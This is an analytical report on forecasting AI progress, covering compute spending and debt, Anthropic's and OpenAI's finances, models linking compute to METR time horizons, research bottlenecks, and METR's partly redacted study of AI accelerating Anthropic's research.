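Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that OpenAI's compute for training and experiments grew by a factor of three to four a year from 2018 to 2025, nearly the same rate as time horizons. If compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and each dollar buys 40% more computing every year (an assumed figure), spending has to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. A developer that spent $30 billion in 2026 would need to spend $1.2 trillion in 2030 and $7.3 trillion in 2032. The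 2032 figure is roughly a quarter of current annual US GDP. Spending growth has to slow before then, so a forecaster needs to estimate when and by how much.

### Spending, revenue and debt in 2026

Much of the money for data centres comes from hyperscalers, the large technology companies that run vast cloud computing services. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending (investment in buildings and equipment) for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. JPMorgan had expected the hyperscalers' operations to generate about the same amount of cash that year, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech's AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). In the third quarter, their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations, according to Goldman Sachs,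 cited in UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

The hyperscalers have borrowed heavily to cover the gap. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that more than $500 billion of AI-related debt had been issued in 2026 by early December. Hyperscalers issued $279 billion of it, over two and a half times their total for 2025. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing to rise by 31% to $685 billion in 2027 and then fall to $531 billion in 2028, UA.News reports. If so, companies would have to pay for any increase in spending in 2028 from revenue, reserves or equity.

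Figures for the frontier developers vary in reliability. Anthropic has published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but quarterly and half-year figures are usually unaudited. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives the 2025 results, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the third-quarter 2026 results.

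OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its figures come mostly from leaked presentations and unnamed people. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) relies on people familiar with the company's finances for its figure on cash burn, the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash it takes in. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) adds revenue and cash reserves. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*, repeats the Financial Times' figure for the operating loss.

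| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic's operating loss, 2025 | Over $8 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Interim company figure |
| Anthropic's operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | Interim company figure |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of October | $81 billion | Company statement |
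| OpenAI's quarterly operating loss | $13.5 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | Forecast in press reports |
| OpenAI's cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Forecast from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's cash, end of third quarter | Over $100 billion | Press report |

Some of Anthropic's headline figures are easy to misread. Of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that mainly reflected the company's rising value, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. The $518 billion that The Korea Times reports Anthropic plans to spend on computing in the coming year is almost certainly a total for many years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists minimum commitments that add up to about $511 billion, in contracts that run as late as 2036.

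Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue, but about 1.3 times its annualized October revenue. Revenue could match that cost within months if the annualized figure kept rising by $10 billion a month, as it did in October. Anthropic would still have to pay for staff, its other compute contracts and other expenses.

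OpenAI has less room to increase its spending. It is now expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and The Information's sources expect it to burn another $40 billion in 2027. A July projection puts its total burn from 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), which leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. On these figures, OpenAI's present cash would run out during 2028 without new funding. It could run out sooner if revenue falls short of the company's forecast, which has revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027 (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*).

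### Credit strains and a record share offering

Investors became more cautious about AI in the autumn of 2026. A Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, published by CNA, tracked spreads (the extra yield a bond pays over a safe benchmark) over the three months to early December. Spreads on bonds for data-centre projects widened by a median of 118 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and Oracle's by 178, while those of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft widened by only 15. On $1 billion of debt, an extra 15 basis points costs $1.5 million a year, which makes little difference to a company of Alphabet's size, but an extra 118 costs $11.8 million, which could stop a data-centre project with a thin margin.

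The worst-hit borrower was CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Yields on four of its unsecured bonds reached about 17.5%. Yet the company expected to pay only 7 to 7.5% on its next loan, because Nvidia's chips would serve as security. That loan would cover more than 90% of the related spending. So far, higher borrowing costs have affected who can build, and on what terms, more than how much they build.

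Credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, also became more expensive. Westbrook's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* put the price of insuring $100 of Oracle's debt at $2.88 a year in mid-October. Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk* used such prices to estimate the chance of default within five years at more than 20% for Oracle and 7% for Nvidia. These estimates are probably too high, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking on risk. Bloomberg attributed the strain more to the volume of new debt than to worse finances, because most of the big borrowers were profitable.

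Credit strains reduce compute when companies cut their plans to reassure lenders. Business Standard's *Credit swaps for tech companies reach records amid supply concerns* reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt fell the most in nearly nine months after the company said it would raise only $20 billion of additional capital over the next several years.

Share prices also fell. The Nasdaq, an American stock market with many technology companies, lost more than 11% between early October and 19 November. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion. Anthropic then sold its shares at $83, above its intended range of $70 to $78, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. It also increased the number of shares on sale by about 19%.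 The shares closed 17% higher on their first day.

Anthropic's public offering and a private sale of shares together raised $107.3 billion. The founders sold some of those shares, so about $105 billion went to the company, roughly equal to a year of payments on its five largest compute deals. About a quarter of the money came from private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). These companies supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, so their purchases are weaker evidence of outside demand than the public sale. OpenAI had more trouble raising money, with only about $15 billion of a planned $20 billion raised after it lowered its target from $30 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times.

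The share offering is good evidence that a lack of money will not stop Anthropic in 2027. It is weaker evidence about the companies that build Anthropic's data centres, because they depend on the credit markets. A developer with plenty of cash can still lose compute if its suppliers cannot borrow. According to Khaleej Times, Anthropic warned in its filing that if these companies' financing became scarce or more costly, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

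Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a loss of funding in late 2026 would mainly reduce its compute from late 2027 or 2028. It could cut some spending sooner, because from early 2027 it can leave its SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. But it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If these are widespread, weak demand or a lack of money is replacing the memory shortage as the main constraint.

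### How customers and researchers compete for compute

Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource that all its work shares, and customers want more of it than the company has. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate how Anthropic divided its spending. The totals and the cost of serving customers come from the company, and the other two rows are the outlet's estimates.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
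|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Serving customers took 27% of the total in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while the share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to two thirds. So serving customers has not been crowding out research at Anthropic. Fast revenue growth made this possible. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for customers, before fees to the partners that resell its models.

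That could change now that Anthropic has public shareholders. Revenue per dollar of total compute reached $2.08 in the second quarter but fell in the third, when compute spending seems to have grown by about $5 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian market report, argues that slower model development could improve efficiency and let Anthropic focus on earning money from its existing models.

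Reducing the share of compute that goes to research would cause a modest one-off delay. If Anthropic cut that share from 66% to 50%, it would lose 0.4 doublings of research compute (log₂(66/50)). The company's compute spending has been doubling about every six months, so research would fall about two and a half months behind. Cutting research also puts later revenue at risk, because customers pay for better models.

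### From slower compute growth to later milestones

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They start by assuming that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

F is an unknown function. Improving the algorithms requires experiments, which use compute E, and ideas become harder to find as research advances. Under a standard economic model of research, the growth rate of A soon settles at a fixed multiple, λ/β, of the growth rate of E. Here λ measures how strongly research responds to more experiment compute, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiment compute grow together, then

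growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the authors infer that γ was constant and that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon. With their estimate of 0.454 for γ and an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β from related work, the horizon grows nearly as fast as compute.

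This makes compute much more important than in the earlier illustration, where it accounted for half of progress and software kept improving regardless. In this model, slower compute growth also slows software, because researchers get fewer chips for experiments. If compute growth halves, the 167-hour milestone arrives 13.5 months late instead of 4.5.

The authors checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms within each family are nearly the same, so compute explains most of the difference in horizon. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between compute and horizon was close to a straight line. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their training compute. The evidence covers only two families,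 and the authors inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattened a little among the largest models, which may mean that extra compute brings smaller gains as models grow.

The model leaves out human researchers and AI systems that do research. Adding human researchers changes the result little. If staff numbers kept growing at OpenAI's past rate of 1.6 times a year, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could change the result much more, and the authors say their model fails if AI labour can speed up software progress without more hardware.

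### The projected delays

To estimate future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the 2029 to 2030 growth rate would continue after 2030 and that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

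| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | About 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | About 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls after the slowdown begins. Suppose that progress drops to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028 (these are round numbers for illustration, not the paper's). A milestone that the old trend would have reached 8 months after that date arrives two years late, one it would have reached after 16 months arrives four years late, and one it would have reached after 28 months arrives seven years late. Reaching 80% success on tasks of a given length takes longer than reaching 50%, so more of that work happens at the slower rate.

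In another version of the analysis, where extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening among the largest models may suggest, the delay to the one-week milestone rose from two years to seven. The long delays therefore depend heavily on a slight curve in the data from two model families.

### Testing the forecast against 2026

OpenAI's plans have grown since the paper appeared. Whitfill and colleagues used an article whose title gives a computing cost of $350 billion. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. The July presentation has $856 billion, though Stan points out that this figure includes infrastructure and may cover more than the earlier one. If the figures are comparable and compute grows 3.5 times a year, the 43% increase from $600 billion to $856 billion would put a developer about three and a half months ahead, and the full increase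 from $350 billion would put it nearly nine months ahead.

In the model, however, the delay depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much the developer has. If OpenAI raised each year's planned spending by the same percentage, the slowdown would still begin around 2028. If it added most of the extra money near 2030, the slowdown would begin later and the delays would shrink.

OpenAI's revenue forecasts offer a rough check on how fast it can afford to increase spending. The July presentation projects that revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. If compute spending grew at that rate and each dollar bought 40% more computing every year, compute would grow about 2.5 times a year. That is 28% fewer doublings a year than if compute grew 3.5 times a year. If progress slowed by the same proportion from now on, a milestone 13.5 months away would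 arrive about five months late, and one 28 months away about 11 months late. These delays are much shorter than those in the paper, but they assume that OpenAI's revenue grows as the company hopes.

The assumption that time horizons grow at a steady rate has not held up well, since their doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that this speedup took little extra spending, because compute costs grew no faster than before. New methods such as RL raised capability while using a fraction of training compute.

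Evidence from inside Anthropic points the same way. METR estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

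This is evidence against strict proportionality, but it is not conclusive, because the model includes experiment compute as well as training compute. Anthropic's total compute spending tripled in 2025 and grew 3.8-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. That is about 22% more doublings a year, far too few to explain progress at 1.9 times the old rate. But spending on training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold, so experiment compute may explain more of the acceleration than total spending does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also raises the possibility that one recent jump in results came from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers could not sustain.

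Faster progress before 2028 also changes which milestones a slowdown can delay. If the frontier horizon was 16 hours in the spring of 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches one working month by about the middle of 2027. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection starts, so the four-year delay to that milestone disappears. The horizon would reach one working year around August 2028, or about two years later if progress fell to a quarter of its rate in January 2028.

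### Ord's argument for slower progress from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because recent gains came from methods that become expensive as developers scale them up. A model learns from every word it predicts in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning (RL) it may work through a long task and learn only whether it succeeded. Ord estimates that RL may use compute up to a million times less efficiently than pretraining.

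Developers could tolerate this while RL was a small part of training. Doubling RL raises the total training budget by 5% if RL takes 5% of it, but by 50% if RL takes half. Ord also argues that much of the gain comes from models reasoning for longer before they answer. Training is a one-off cost, but someone has to pay for the extra inference every time the model runs.

Epoch AI replied that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls quickly, so the extra cost of longer reasoning is temporary. Anthropic's figures partly support this. The company says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that it cut prices without reducing its margins. The falling share of compute that goes to customers also suggests that longer reasoning has not made Anthropic's models too expensive to sell.

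Cheaper inference helps a developer less when it needs its newest model to reason at length on hard research problems, because the savings are largest for capabilities that already exist. It also does not make RL training more efficient. In the terms of Whitfill and colleagues, Ord expects γ to fall, as their version with diminishing returns assumes. The acceleration that METR measured up to October 2026 shows no sign of such a fall, but Ord's forecast is for 2027 and later.

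## Limits inside AI research, and how far AI can lift them

A developer with enough money can still slow down if it exhausts the useful training data, lacks chips for experiments, finds new ideas harder to come by, or produces work faster than its staff can check it. AI systems can ease some of these limits by doing part of the research. Estimates of how much they already speed it up range from about 1.5 times to 12 times, largely because some refer to how fast a person works and others to how fast the models improve.

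### Training data

The supply of human-written text for pretraining language models is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

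A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that stock. Developers get the most from a pretraining budget by increasing model size and the amount of text in proportion, so the text grows with the square root of the compute. If training compute grows 3.5 times a year, the text grows about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a training run would need the whole stock after nearly five years, in the first half of 2029. If only 100 trillion tokens are available, the date moves to mid-2027.

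Running out of new text would slow progress but not stop it. A developer could train a larger model on the same text, repeat the best of that text in training, buy private data or have models generate more text. Each option would probably give less improvement per unit of compute than new text. Outsiders will struggle to predict the slowdown because frontier developers seldom publish how much text they use.

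RL needs a different kind of data, tasks that each come with a way to grade the attempts. These are cheap to produce in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Start-ups now build such tasks, called RL environments. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists interviews with 18 people at these start-ups and at AI laboratories. Tasks that only an experienced person can grade cost more to produce. A shortage of them would probably mean fast gains on work a program can check and slow gains elsewhere. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with models doing worse on tasks that required judgment, though a lack of training tasks is only one possible cause.

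### Experiment compute

Compute for experiments is a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research, according to METR (2026). Researchers can replace some large experiments with small ones, but the results don't always hold for larger models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million, on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes much of the saving to better algorithms, including a design that activates only part of the model for each token. It also notes that the most valuable of these methods work best at scale. A researcher who tried one on a tiny model might see little benefit and drop it.

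Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suggests that this dependence on scale could slow software progress, because developers may have to keep enlarging their training runs to discover and exploit new methods. He calls the argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers might get around the problem, for example by getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from small tests.

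### Replacing compute with labour

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, as with drivers and lorries. A high value means that plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. For research output R, labour L and experiment compute E, with equal weights, the usual formula is

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

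All three quantities start at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula simplifies to R = 2/(1/L + 1/E). Ten times the labour with the same compute gives 2/1.1, or 1.8 times the output. As labour keeps growing, 1/L shrinks towards zero and output approaches a limit of 2. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × E), so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the output, and output has no upper limit.

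| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The elasticity matters moderately in the near term and much more later. If AI raises research labour tenfold, software accounts for half of progress, and software progress speeds up in proportion to research output, then overall progress runs 1.4 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.1 times as fast at 1. A milestone that would have taken 13.5 months takes 9.6 or 6.5 months instead, a difference of about three months. With unlimited AI labour, the speedup is still limited to 1.5-fold at the lower elasticity but has no limit at the higher one.

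The equal weights are an assumption too. If compute had a weight of three quarters, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 1.33 instead of 2.

Published estimates differ on which row of the table applies. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used staff and compute figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw compute, they found that labour and compute were good substitutes, with an elasticity well above 1. When they instead measured compute against the size of frontier models, they found that the two were complements, with an elasticity below 1. The compute available to each researcher grew steeply over the decade, but so did the compute needed for an experiment near the frontier.

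So the estimate depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and Ho finds the evidence on that weak. The data cover only four companies over ten years, a period when AI did little of the research. In a November 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, Ho and Whitfill wrote that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and called for experiments. A developer could run one by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and comparing what they discover.

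An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems a reasonable starting range for the next year or two. OpenAI's researchers are willing to give up compute for coding agents, which suggests that some substitution is possible. But nobody has reported rapid software progress at a laboratory whose compute did not grow.

### Ideas that get harder to find

If researchers find the easy improvements first, each later one takes more work. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues used for time horizons, β stands for this effect and λ for the response of research to extra input. In one common form, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to

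R^λ / A^β

With R fixed, growth slows as A rises. AI adds a feedback loop, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose each doubling of AI labour raises research input by w doublings. One doubling of efficiency then leads to a further w × λ/β doublings. If this product exceeds 1, each round is larger than the last and progress speeds up without new hardware, but if it is below 1, each round is smaller than the last.

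The earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β can serve as an illustration, although it comes from work on experiment compute. If labour alone drove research, w would be 1 and the product would be 0.95, which is so close to the threshold that the gap is well within any plausible error. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity is 1, w is 0.5 and the product falls to 0.475. If the elasticity is below 1, w keeps shrinking as labour outgrows compute. The case for a self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends at least as much on the need for compute as on how hard ideas are to find.

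But Ho also thinks some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and higher estimates make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed in METR's *Notes* a new paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

A loop below the threshold can still shorten a timeline. AI labour can raise the pace for months or years before the effect fades, and outside inputs such as new chips keep feeding the loop. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

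### Human judgment and review

AI can write code much faster than people can judge its quality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as before. Each change may still need someone to choose the goal, read the result and decide what to try next.

METR has measured part of this burden. In March 2026, it reported on AI agents' fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR notes that the agents might have done better with human feedback, but giving feedback also takes people's time.

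Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, tried to infer research output from the growth in code. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied standard economic models, each of which implied that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive. Kwa works at METR and says that colleagues there disagree.

The bottleneck would be strongest if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of human thought. As a reader argued in reply to Kwa, a researcher who spends half her week coding and half on everything else would then produce only twice as much code if coding became instantaneous, because the other work would fill her whole week. An eightfold rise would mean that coding had taken at least seven eighths of her time, or that much of the new code is worth less. A comment on the same post describes the second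 case, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

The share of time that people still spend on judgment is therefore a better guide to future speedups than the amount of code. If people spend half their time on judgment, AI can at most double their output. To increase their output tenfold, AI would have to take over nine tenths of the work, including much of the reviewing.

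### Testing in the real world

Narayanan argues that agents have to learn from failures in real use, which would limit how quickly they can improve even if laboratory work speeds up. Suppose a developer needs eight rounds of improvement to reach the required reliability, and each round takes three months of use to collect enough failures. The product would take two years even if AI cut the engineering time between rounds to zero. More customers would reveal common failures sooner, but not failures that take months to appear.

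This limit mostly doesn't apply to the milestone that worries Cotra, because AI companies can test a coding or research agent on their own work the same day. For other milestones, her reply depends on whether the skills models learn in games, code and simulations transfer to new settings.

Evidence from Anthropic supports Cotra on the first point. Much of the recent acceleration there comes from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Anthropic evidently did not need to wait for customers to try each new model before developing the next, although customers' use of earlier models may have helped.

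There is much less evidence about transfer. Anthropic measured gains on well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how those gains carry over to broader ones. Narayanan's limit could still delay a milestone such as reliable medical agents in hospitals by years.

### Estimates made before November 2026

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up research predate METR's study of Anthropic, and several predate the models in that study. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises two trials in which METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, while the newer models in the second trial seemed to speed them up.

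By then the method had stopped working well, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is.

Surveys, by contrast, tend to overstate how much AI helps. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the increase in value than any other group. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier research, in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

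Other researchers made informed guesses. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, put the speedup in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a much higher figure, gave low-confidence guesses of 1.55 times for research labour as a whole and 1.75 times for engineering.

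| Source | What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey | Value of participants' own work | 1.4 to 2 times |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Speed of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | About 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | Speed of research labour at Anthropic | About 1.55 times |
| Kwa | Output per Anthropic researcher | Over 2 times |

All four figures describe people's work. AI progress also depends on compute, so it should rise by less. If labour and compute have equal weights, the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and compute stays fixed, doubling the labour gives 1.4 times as much research. If software accounts for half of AI progress, the overall pace then rises by about 20%.

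### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The company gave them scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code statistics, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's account.

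The 1.9-fold acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) is estimated from scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. Including Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card (the technical report that accompanies a model).

METR's overall judgment is less precise than that interval. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that team members disagreed.

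METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the present acceleration than that AI caused most of it. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. New methods can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research, as reasoning models seem to have done in the earlier data Epoch AI examined.

Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR found these answers hard to interpret. In its May review, it had warned that a similar survey at Anthropic provided little evidence, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions. Staff also told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, though there were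 signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Its list of bottlenecks also leaves out human review and real-world testing. The finding is evidence against a hard stop before late 2027, but forecasters can infer little from it about a gradual slowdown.

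METR's own summary, as translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons why the study could be wrong in either direction. METR may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if the index relies too heavily on checkable tasks, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR may have underestimated it if growth has sped up again very recently, if further automation is about to raise the pace, or if the index misses some of the models' real-world effects.

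### What the redactions leave open

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted it extensively, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Their agreement allowed METR to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

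There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to models. According to Mowshowitz, its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result went against their prior view. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence allows several interpretations, and other researchers might have chosen a different one.

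Anthropic's earlier public statement was more cautious than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

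The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the November report that Anthropic had crossed it.

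Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. That analysis would be most useful if it separated the effect of AI labour from the effect of extra compute for experiments.

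### How the finding fits with other evidence

The staff's twelvefold figure and METR's twofold figure may be consistent. Suppose that AI's help alone raises overall progress to 1.45 times its old rate, which is about half of the measured acceleration, and that software accounts for half of progress. Software must then advance 1.9 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, this takes 3.6 times the labour at an elasticity of substitution of 1, and 19 times at 0.5. A twelvefold increase is within this range, but so are many other figures. Anthropic's spending on research compute also grew almost fivefold in a year, so less extra labour may have been enough.

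Results from actual research tasks are weaker than the index suggests. For example, Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal time horizon, though the company's changing mix of tasks weakens this evidence. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and it appeared in July, before Anthropic had finished training two of the three models behind METR's latest estimate.

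These findings are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because AI can speed up research considerably by doing the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the answers. But the findings make it less likely that AI will soon remove people from the process, as the fastest forecasts require. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could approach full automation by the end of that year. A simpler model that Kwa described in METR's *Notes* in February 2026 gave about 2032 for 99% automation. Kwa's forecast predates most of the evidence of acceleration, and Todd's assumes that the last and hardest parts of research will be automated at the same pace as the first.

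### Turning a research limit into months

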